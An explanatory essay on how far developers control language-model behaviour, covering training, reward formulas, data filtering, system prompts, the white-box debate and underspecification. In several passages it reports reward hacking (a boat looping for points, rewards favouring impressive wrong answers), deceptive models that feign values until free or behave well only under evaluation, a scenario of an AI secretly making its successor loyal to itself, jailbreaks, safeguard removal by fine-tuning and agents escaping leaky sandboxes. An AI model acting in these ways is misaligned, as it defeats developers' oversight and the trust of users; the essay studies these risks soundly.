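# Does AI behaviour follow from engineering choices? What developers can set, inspect and select before deployment

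## What is claimed, and how an AI system is made

A large language model is a computer system that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Their developers, the companies that train the models and decide whether to release them, increasingly let them work as "agents" that run code, browse the web and operate other software with little supervision. One of the main disputes in AI safety is how far developers control what these systems do.

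One answer is that developers control it much as manufacturers control any product. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), put this briefly: artificial intelligence is like any other technology, in that people develop it by increments, design it to satisfy many conditions, test it before they put it to use and keep adjusting it for safety. Spelled out as an argument about language models, the view has four steps:

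1. Developers choose how to train a model.
2. Those choices fix how the model behaves.
3. Developers can examine the finished model.
4. Developers release only what passes.

If all four steps hold, advanced AI will do what its makers meant it to do. But the argument does not depend equally on each step. If training choices fixed behaviour in every situation, testing would be a formality. If examination were good enough, it would hardly matter that training is unpredictable, because a developer could keep training and discarding models until it found a good one. So the argument can tolerate weakness in either training or examination, as long as the other is strong. The claim about release differs because it concerns how companies behave, and a company with an excellent test can still release a model that fails it.

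### From random numbers to a chatbot

Everything a language model does comes from its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a fixed set of arithmetic operations, written by engineers, that combines the weights with the input. A random number generator sets the initial weights, starting from a single number called the seed. Given any text, the model calculates a probability for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. These probabilities are useless while the weights are random, and training adjusts the weights to improve them.

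Pretraining, the first and largest stage, does this with an enormous body of text. Suppose a sentence reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The training program computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability: about 1.6 here, against 0.1 if the model had assigned "Paris" 0.9. For a text of $T$ words the total is

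$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $x_t$ for the word in position $t$. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers this number. Calculus supplies, for every single weight, the direction in which a small nudge would raise the loss, and how steeply. The program moves every weight a little the opposite way,

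$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

and then takes the next batch of text and does the same again. The step size $\eta$ is one of the things engineers choose. They do not choose the values at which the weights end up. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to knobs, like the temperature control of a shower, that training turns a little at a time in response to the error.

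Trott notes that models trained to predict the next word become sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, and even to what a character in a story does or doesn't know. Nobody taught the models these things separately; training produced them because they help predict the next word. One mechanism that researchers have found inside several models, though no engineer put it there, is the induction circuit. If the current word has appeared earlier in the text, this circuit predicts whatever followed it last time.

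A model fresh from pretraining continues documents, which is not the same as being helpful. Give it a question and it may well carry on with four more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gives a plain account of the usual methods in a conversation with Google's James Manyika, LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. In one method, experts write good answers and the developer trains the model further on them, with gradient descent as before. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Human raters often supply the scores. Where the attempts are computer programs or mathematical proofs, a machine can check them. In symbols, training now pushes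 up the expected score

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

where $y$ is an attempt and $r(y)$ its score. The developer writes $r$, or hires the people who supply it. The model produces $y$, and whatever happens to score well gets reinforced, including things the developer never thought of.

LeCun also says that post-training is limited because the number of possible questions is infinite. Developers fine-tune for the common ones, which leaves a long tail of prompts outside the training set. A model's responses to those prompts depend on how it generalises from what it saw in training.

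Throughout a training run, the program saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Developers can test a checkpoint, keep it, go back to it or discard it. The model the public uses is one of these checkpoints.

### No line to point to

In a bank's payment software, a programmer has written an instruction to refuse any withdrawal that exceeds the balance. If a customer overdraws anyway, an engineer can find the faulty instruction, correct it and test the software against the bank's specification. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, there is no such instruction to find. The code that ran was multiplying and adding, and the same code with other weights would have produced something else. To change the behaviour, the developer trains the model further, rewords the instructions it receives, or puts a filter around it. No specification lists the right response to every input,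 so a passed test shows less than it does for the bank's software.

Trott writes that he doesn't know exactly how a toaster oven works but assumes that someone does. That assumption fails for language models because people mostly do not know which weights produce which behaviour, even though they know the training objective, the training method and (inside the company at least) every weight.

A lot of ordinary software surrounds a model, and engineers control that software as they would any other. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out, in their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that social media recommender systems use machine learning but still need hand-written components that can run to about a million lines of code. Engineers likewise write the rules on which files an AI agent can open and which websites it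 can reach, but they have less direct control over what it will try to do with that access.

### Three meanings of "determined"

People who say that a developer's choices determine a model's behaviour may mean that the choices cause the behaviour, that someone could predict it from the choices, or that the developer intended it. Much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these meanings.

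The claim that engineering choices cause AI behaviour is easy to accept, because no mysterious outside influence enters the training process. Running the same training code on the same data with the same random seed produces nearly the same weights. Small differences can arise because computers round numbers, so the result depends on the order in which they are added, and that order may vary between runs on large clusters of chips. Engineers who force a fixed order can get identical weights.

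An example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay shows how little follows from that. A program learned a boat-racing game by reinforcement learning, with points as its reward. It learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets and scoring each time, and never headed for the finish line. The game, the reward and the training code caused every turn the boat made, and a faithful rerun should reproduce the loop. But the people who chose points as the reward wanted the boat to race, and they evidently did not foresee the loop and certainly did not want it.

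Developers can also predict behaviour they do not intend. For example, they can predict with confidence that a new model will sometimes state falsehoods.

The claim that AI behaviour follows from engineering choices is therefore close to a truism if it is about causes. Justifying trust in a released model takes much more. Either the model must behave as the developer intended, or the developer must find out in time that it doesn't. Running the model shows how it behaves, but only on the inputs the developer thinks to try.

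### Those who trust engineering and testing

Pinker thinks the standard disaster stories are self-refuting. They require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but idiotic enough to give it control of the world "without testing how it works". They also require a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands instructions, whereas Pinker considers the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions part of intelligence. He supports this with a historical argument that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century because governments and engineers learned from the accidents. His description of AI systems as narrow devices that map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs is now out of date, but his argument about testing doesn't depend on it.

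Narayanan and Kapoor are often grouped with Pinker, and like him they are confident that nobody hands important decisions to an untried system. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of anything that matters. They consider deception, where a model behaves well under evaluation and badly afterwards, "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They say developers have advantages in dealing with it, including the ability to examine the system's internals.

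"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, does not claim that training determines behaviour. It calls attempts to train models to refuse misuse extremely brittle, and expects them to remain so, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often can't see. It also acknowledges that testing has missed failures that look obvious in hindsight. "Sydney", the early chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected conversations of more than a few turns. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in validation but missed two thirds of cases in use; one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The essay therefore places the main defences downstream of the model, in monitoring, restricted access, automatic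 cut-offs and better security for whatever an AI might attack. It classes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true probability is zero.

LeCun said in 2023, as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records, that it is a very strong assumption to think people could be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not smart enough to design good objectives for them. In the same answer he said that future systems would not follow the blueprint of ChatGPT, and his optimism is largely about those future systems. In his design, a system would use a model of the world to predict the result of each possible action, and would search for actions that satisfy an objective. The objective can include guardrails, as he explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, so that the system would weigh safety each time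 it computes an output. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his expectation as safety by construction, comparable to that of aircraft.

LeCun has been much less positive about present models. He told a Paris audience in February 2025 that language models rely on fine-tuning for safety, and that he wants systems that are safe by design instead (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes the talk). In a lecture at Brown University (2026), he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous. Yet in October 2026 he blamed a run of incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it, so this puts the fault in the ordinary software around the model. At a Seoul press conference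 that month, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets, according to the Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. These remarks are not flatly inconsistent, since a model can refuse most dangerous questions without being safe by design, but anyone who cites LeCun in support of today's training methods should specify which remarks they mean.

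### "Grown, not crafted"

The best-known statement of the opposing view is the slogan "AI is grown, not crafted", which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that developers understand the procedure that produces the weights but not what the weights have come to do. The drives that emerge need not match what training rewarded and may be alien, a theme of Soares's interview in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. On this view, the boat is typical, and more capable systems will find loops that are worse and harder to spot. Another Clearer Thinking episode, with their colleague Malo Bourgon, raises the question of how anyone could tell real safety from surface obedience if nobody can reliably inspect a model's learned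 goals.

Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun but disagrees with him on most of these questions. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that engineers design how an AI learns but do not directly design its behaviour. What it learns is complex and opaque, which makes it hard to rule out unseen intentions.

Bengio also argues that an AI may follow the wording of its safety instructions but not their intent. Suppose people give it a goal $G$ and a safety specification $S$, both written in ordinary language and therefore only approximate. If the AI can easily reach $G$ while respecting every reading of $S$, there is no problem. If it can't, the search for a way to satisfy both will tend to find readings of $S$ that fit its wording but defeat its purpose, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. The problem grows with the difficulty of the task,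 so easy tests won't reveal it. Bengio also doubts that companies will release only what is safe, because profit and safety sometimes conflict, and under great uncertainty a group of developers can easily convince itself that it will find a sufficient solution.

### Positions in between

Trott has used the growing metaphor himself and has mixed feelings about it. He likes the comparison of engineers to gardeners, who choose the soil, seeds, water and light but don't direct the growth. Engineers similarly set the data, objective, architecture and starting weights without controlling the mechanisms that form. But the metaphor doesn't specify what people fail to understand. He would rather say directly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things as well, or how it does them. This claim is narrower than Yudkowsky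 and Soares's and includes no forecast about drives.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that AI will lead to catastrophe, which Grace says someone might yet fill. One gap concerns the distance, $d$, between the values a developer trains for and the values the AI ends up with. Finite training data keeps $d$ above zero. Worse, training could produce a system with some other goal that understands its situation and feigns the right values until it is free to act, in which case $d$ could be anything. If developers avoid that, she finds it plausible that $d$ is very small. Image generators learned what human faces look like from examples, and they almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. To her, the fear that an AI will miss one vital component of human values resembles a worry about people writing those values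 down by hand.

So Grace thinks training might well deliver roughly what developers train for, but she is far less confident that they could tell whether it had. People do not understand these systems well enough to know what their values are or how they will behave in a given case, and she considers this a serious disadvantage for AI systems competing with human workers. Even a perfectly aligned system would have this disadvantage, because an employer who cannot verify the alignment must still allow for the chance that it is missing.

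## What developers can set, and what each setting does to behaviour

Developers control six main settings. Four change the weights: the pretraining text, the example answers and the rewards used in post-training, and a written specification of good behaviour, which affects the weights through the other three. The system prompt and the tool permissions don't change the weights, but apply each time the model runs. Developers can calculate the effects of some settings in advance, but can only learn the effects of others by trying them.

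### Pretraining data

A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read, so developers shape it by running programs that remove documents and by adding documents of their own. Removal works well when the target is knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on about 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how they filtered that text. One program searched for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with at least two of them to a second program, which judged whether the text was about dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents never needed the second check, so filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did. In a stricter version, the researchers removed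 every document the blocklist caught, about one in twelve.

The filtered models kept their general knowledge but scored at about chance on questions about weapons-related biology, at least when the format didn't let them compare the answer options. When the researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps, the models resisted relearning it far better than models with other safeguards did. Safeguards that developers add in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. One of the best of these failed quickly when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which have nothing to do with weapons.

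However, a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. The researchers also doubt that filtering works for dispositions, such as a tendency to produce abuse or to go along with harmful requests. A model is unlikely to reconstruct a precise fact about a virus if it never saw the few documents containing it, but it needs no precise knowledge to produce abuse. Other groups found that removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour, possibly because the models had never learned to recognise it.

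For dispositions, adding text looks more promising. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model behaves worse because its training text contains so much about AI behaving badly. They compared four models, again with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's documents showed the AIs behaving badly, while the other's showed them behaving well and explained why.

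The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned (in keeping with what the developers want) and one misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in some of the questions, but the researchers held back 1,503 questions for which they had generated no documents. Before post-training, the models picked the misaligned action this often:

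| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so neither 45% nor 51% is good evidence of a settled tendency. The claim that stories about bad AI make models bad therefore depends mostly on the comparison with the filtered model. The fall to 9% is much more convincing, and the held-back questions make it unlikely that the model had just memorised answers. However, the result comes from small models answering a questionnaire. It doesn't show whether the same training would restrain a capable agent with access to a company's files, and Tice and colleagues say their models could not support such a test.

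Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. After post-training, a model trained this way picked the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for one trained on them throughout. Average scores on general ability tests fell by a fairly modest two to four percentage points.

In two studies, researchers had complete control over the training data, but its effect on the models was the opposite of what one would expect from its content. Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, a model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was *less* misaligned than one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to find and suppress in post-training. However, adding similar documents late in pretraining did have a lasting bad effect. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology into the training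 text, expecting it to obscure any real knowledge that had slipped through the filter, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess well on the test.

### Example answers

Developers have exact control over what the example answers in post-training say, but the model has to extrapolate from them to every other prompt.

The experiment on alignment pretraining gives some idea of how far such examples reach. All four models went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations, including about 150,000 on safety, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with ordinary pretraining text still picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, even with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The best model got slightly worse after post-training, going from 9% to about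 13% when tested without that instruction. Tice and colleagues attribute these results to a mismatch between the safety examples, which were about users who ask for toxic or dangerous material, and the test questions, which were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. If they are right, the safety examples did little to improve behaviour in the kinds of situations they didn't cover.

The effect of fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, may also be shallow. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work which found that the model typically learns a thin "wrapper" around its existing abilities, which remain. This is consistent with how easily a few hundred steps of training can remove a safeguard.

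### Reward

Reinforcement learning is the setting whose effect is easiest to write down. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the same thing for the model as it stood before this stage. The standard objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new model favours answers that were improbable under the old one. Developers include the penalty because a model trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. They choose $\beta$, which sets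 the strength of the penalty.

The best possible $\pi$ has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. It becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

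The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a model has two possible answers to some prompt, and gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The developer prefers the second, so it gets a reward of 1 and the first gets 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first answer keeps its weight of $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$, and the second gets $0.1 \times e^{2} \approx 0.74$. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives the second answer a probability of about 45%, up from 10%. With $\beta = 1$ it would reach only 23%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it would exceed 99.9%.

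The starting probability matters as much as the reward. If the preferred answer had started at 0.01%, the same reward and the same $\beta$ of 0.5 would raise it to only about 0.07%. Raising it to 45% would take a reward of about 4.5 instead of 1. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward. In practice, rare answers are even harder to reinforce, because the program can only reward attempts the model produces, and a very rare answer may never come up during training. Pretraining therefore limits what rewards can do later, which is one reason to care about the dispositions a model has before post-training.

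For a given reward, the developer can calculate where training is heading, but the reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose the example has a third answer, one that is wrong but looks impressive to whoever does the scoring. The starting probabilities are now 0.89 for the poor answer, 0.10 for the good one and 0.01 for the impressive fake, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum gives the good answer 34% and the fake 25%. A developer who wants the poor answer to appear less often might reduce $\beta$ to 0.2. That nearly eliminates the poor answer, but the fake rises to 93% and the good answer drops to 6%. The formula amplifies mistakes in the reward just as it amplifies correct judgements, and here reducing $\beta$ makes the mistake dominate. The boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race is an example from an actual training run.

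A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one prompt changes the answers to others, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the task. The formula doesn't capture this because it treats each prompt separately.

Some developers train without a separate reward, using pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Tice and colleagues applied one such method, direct preference optimisation, to their 270,000 pairs. It uses the formula above in reverse, treating the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one as a measure of its implied reward. It adjusts the weights until the better answer in each pair has the higher implied reward. The stand-in problem remains because the pairs still depend on somebody's judgement of which answer is better.

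### Written specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe in ordinary language how each company wants its models to behave. Part of the Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of businesses that build products on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution devotes more of its length to the values and character the company hopes Claude will have, and the reasons for them.

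Developers have to train a written specification into a model's weights, because a model doesn't follow the document the way ordinary software follows its code. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's original method, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become training examples. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices determine the reward. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains the model to reason about the relevant parts of the specification before it answers. A specification therefore helps developers produce examples and rewards consistently and in bulk, but it adds no new kind of control over the weights. Any misreading by the judging model also goes into the reward.

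Developers can also shape behaviour more directly by training the model on documents that describe an AI's intended values and conduct. They can add these documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that the documents could implant beliefs and steer how the model responded to later fine-tuning, and that they improved its behaviour in situations the fine-tuning hadn't covered. This is useful because a set of example answers usually fits several motives, and a document can indicate which one the developer intended.

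But the method was less effective when the documents described a behaviour without giving direct examples of it and the fine-tuning data had none either. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* concludes that such documents work best together with post-training and cannot make up for structural faults in it. A company can therefore publish a good specification and still have a model that departs from it wherever training included too few examples. Publishing the specification is still useful because outsiders and staff can compare the model's behaviour with what the company said it intended, which makes it harder to pass off a failure as a design choice.

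### The system prompt

The system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator puts before every conversation. It might tell the model to call itself by a certain name, answer briefly and refuse to discuss competitors. In the notation of the reward formula, it changes the prompt $x$ and leaves $\pi$ unchanged. Engineers can change or restore it in minutes. The drawback is that its effect depends entirely on how the trained model responds to its wording.

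In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. Days later xAI apologised and published an account of the cause. According to xAI, engineers had updated the code that feeds instructions to the model late on 7 July. The update unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for about sixteen hours. xAI tested the effect of removing different lines and identified three as responsible. Those lines instructed Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to pick up the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

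None of these lines is an instruction to express hatred. According to xAI, the combination led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Grok matched the tone of extremists when they were in the thread. xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

xAI was keen to stress that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is true of what changed that night. It is less convincing as an explanation of the behaviour, because instructions to be blunt and engaging produce praise of Hitler only in a model whose weights turn them into that. The company's account is also the account of an interested party. Still, taken at face value, it suggests that the system prompt is easy to repair and hard to predict. Engineers found the responsible lines within days by trial and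 error. Nobody had found them by reading the instructions beforehand, although they were in plain English.

The measured effect of a system prompt can also be modest. In the alignment pretraining experiment, an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless reduced misaligned choices but did not make up for the difference in training. With the instruction, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs.

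### Tool permissions

Tool permissions are the most exact of the six settings. If the surrounding software gives an agent no way to send email, the agent can't send any, even if its weights would lead it to try. This is conventional engineering, and like other software it fails through bugs and oversights. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes was about such failures.

Permissions also interact with the other settings. The filtered models knew no dangerous biology but could use it as soon as someone supplied the text, so adding a web search tool could partly undo the filtering of pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could train a model without the sensitive knowledge, then connect it to a database of that knowledge only for users it trusts. The company would then control access through software, which is much firmer than the approximate control it has through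 the weights. This only works if the company keeps the model on its own servers, because anyone can attach any tools they like once the weights are public.

Permissions are exact but coarse. A permission can stop an agent from writing to a folder, but it cannot restrict the agent to writing sensible things there.

### The white-box argument

So far, some settings look precise and others imprecise. In their essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that the settings together give developers far more control than pessimists admit. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

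Pope and Belrose mainly compare developing AI with raising children. Parents can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain. They can only offer role models, rewards and punishments, which are unreliable because a child may rebel and do the opposite. Even so, most people turn out reasonably well. An AI, by contrast, is what Pope and Belrose call a white box, because developers can read every weight and use gradient descent to compute how to adjust each one to get a desired change. Developers also control everything the model sees during training, and can reset it after an experiment and rerun the test with one thing altered. Pope and Belrose conclude that these much better methods ought to work on AI, since crude ones mostly work on humans.

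They apply this to the fear of a model that secretly plans to harm people. Such a plan needs machinery inside the network, and they argue that gradient descent will tend to dismantle that machinery and reuse the parts for something that improves performance.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) asks everyone to stop arguing over the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree on two facts. The first is that developers can inspect every weight of a language model and run gradient descent on it, which is impossible even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if a model reliably answers "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aeroplane designers can probably work out fairly quickly why their plane tends to pitch left in thin air. Byrnes thinks neither fact alone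 is enough to make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

Byrnes's larger objection is that the argument fits today's language models but may not fit their successors. He expects powerful AI to resemble a brain more closely and to keep learning while it works. A person can hold a secret desire for years without acting on it, and millions of intervening thoughts don't erase it. Test results would also become less reliable over time, because continued learning would change the system that the developer tested. For AI trained like current language models, he finds many of the optimistic and many of the pessimistic claims plausible.

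In Belrose's view, the argument doesn't depend on language models and holds wherever developers adjust the system directly, with gradient descent or something like it, instead of relying on rewards and punishments. If the AI keeps learning, developers can let it learn in a range of test environments and see what happens. They can also interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself in human language or return it to an earlier state. Replying to another commenter, Byrnes wrote that he expects future systems to always be working out new things, in endlessly varied jobs, as a company founder is. He therefore dislikes plans in which developers put an AI through standard tests and then assume it won't change much in use.

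Nate Soares, who by his own account had only skimmed the essay, objected that having the weights is very different from understanding them. He agreed that people could probably work out what goes on inside these systems, given time. But he expects that understanding to produce more capable AI well before anyone learns enough to align it. An AI will certainly be able to work out what humans want, he argued, but it need not care, and he accused the essay of confusing the two. Its aims may coincide with ours within the narrow conditions of training, but they can diverge when it becomes more capable and has new options.

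Pope answered that Soares had misread the central point, which has almost nothing to do with understanding. He said gradient descent gives better control than outside rewards do, even if the person running it has no idea how the network works. As for caring, he and Belrose had argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and build into its decisions, so training would produce an aligned system before one able to overthrow civilisation.

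Pope is right on the narrow point. Developers can train a network without understanding it, and parents have nothing like gradient descent. If a developer can score a behaviour on a set of inputs, training can usually make that behaviour much more or less common on those inputs. The reward formula shows how strong the pressure from training can be.

But the gradient comes from the training examples and the score, and from nothing else. If some piece of the network makes no difference to the model's outputs on any training example, then changing it slightly doesn't change the loss, and the gradient for it is zero:

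$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 0$$

Gradient descent on the training score would not change a secret plan that has no effect on behaviour during training. Pope and Belrose could reply that idle machinery wastes capacity, so training will put it to use. Many training programs also pull all weights gently towards zero, which would gradually erase anything truly idle. These points make a completely separate secret plan less likely, but they are weaker against a tendency that shares its machinery with useful work. An AI that is honest because honesty scores well and one that is honest because it values honesty might use largely the same parts, and both would get full marks wherever lying scores badly.

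Anyone who has the weights shares this advantage with developers. They can run gradient descent on the model, and a few hundred steps are often enough to remove a safeguard. Pope similarly sees jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get round a model's rules, as evidence that AI is controllable, since the model follows whoever applied a technique last. That may be a fair description of the technology, but it does little to reassure a developer who wanted its own choices to last.

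The white-box case seems stronger on repeatable experiments than on access to weights. The researchers who trained models on stories of bad AI, and those who trained them on false biology, had full access to their models and still predicted the outcome wrongly. They discovered this because they could train comparison models and measure them. At scale, however, such experiments need a lot of computing. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took around 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, for models far smaller than the leading ones. The team didn't have the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so they couldn't say how much their results would have varied with the seed alone.

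## Why the same training can produce different behaviour in new situations

The random seed of a training run usually sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Developers don't choose it for the behaviour it will produce. Two runs that differ only in their seeds normally end with almost the same test score, but they can behave quite differently on inputs unlike those in the test, because there is usually more than one way to fit the training data.

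Researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on the available tests but behave differently elsewhere. Those tests mostly use held-out data, which are examples the developer set aside before training, drawn from the same source as the training data.

### A model with two weights

The smallest model that shows the problem has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its developer wants it to output $x_1$. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 if a photograph contains a bird and −1 if it doesn't, and $x_2$ does the same for trees. Every photograph in the developer's collection contains both a bird and a tree, or neither, so the two inputs are always equal. If $x$ is their shared value, the prediction is $(w_1+w_2)x$, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the collection perfectly. The weights (1, 0) use only the bird and (0, 1)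 only the trees. Testing on held-out photographs can't distinguish these two solutions, because those photographs come from the same collection.

Now the model gets a photograph of a bird over the sea, represented by the input (1, −1). The weights (1, 0) give the correct output, 1, while the weights (0, 1) give −1.

Where gradient descent ends up is easy to work out here. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope is the same for both weights:

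$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (w_1 + w_2 - 1)\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$$

Every step therefore moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. If training starts from $(a, b)$, the sum of the weights goes to 1 while the difference stays at $a-b$, so the weights end at

$$\left(\frac{1+a-b}{2},\ \frac{1-a+b}{2}\right)$$

For the bird over the sea, the prediction is $w_1 - w_2$, which training leaves at its starting value, $a-b$. A run that starts from (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and predicts 0.4. One that starts from (−0.2, 0.5) ends at (0.15, 0.85) and predicts −0.7. Both runs have perfect test scores.

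Many training programs gently pull the weights towards zero. Doing so here would shrink the difference between the two weights, so every run would end close to (½, ½) and answer about 0. The answer would no longer depend on the seed, but it would still be wrong.

Adding photographs in which the inputs differ does work. If some of the training examples are (1, −1) with the target 1, then (1, 0) is the only pair of weights that fits every example, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. A few such examples are enough, though learning from them takes longer. If they make up 2% of the data and the rest are all (1, 1), the difference between the weights approaches its correct value about fifty times more slowly than the sum does.

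Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this combined rate. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives 0.2 a day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with two. The early curves are the same, but in the standard model about 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted simulated case counts by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their starting value of $D$. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as data on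 how long patients stay infectious.

### Runs that differ only in the seed

The team of about forty researchers, most of them at Google, then looked for the same thing in full-sized neural networks. They trained a network many times, changing only the seed or a similarly arbitrary detail, and checked that all the copies did about equally well on held-out data. Then they stress-tested the copies on inputs that differed from the training data in ways that would matter in practice.

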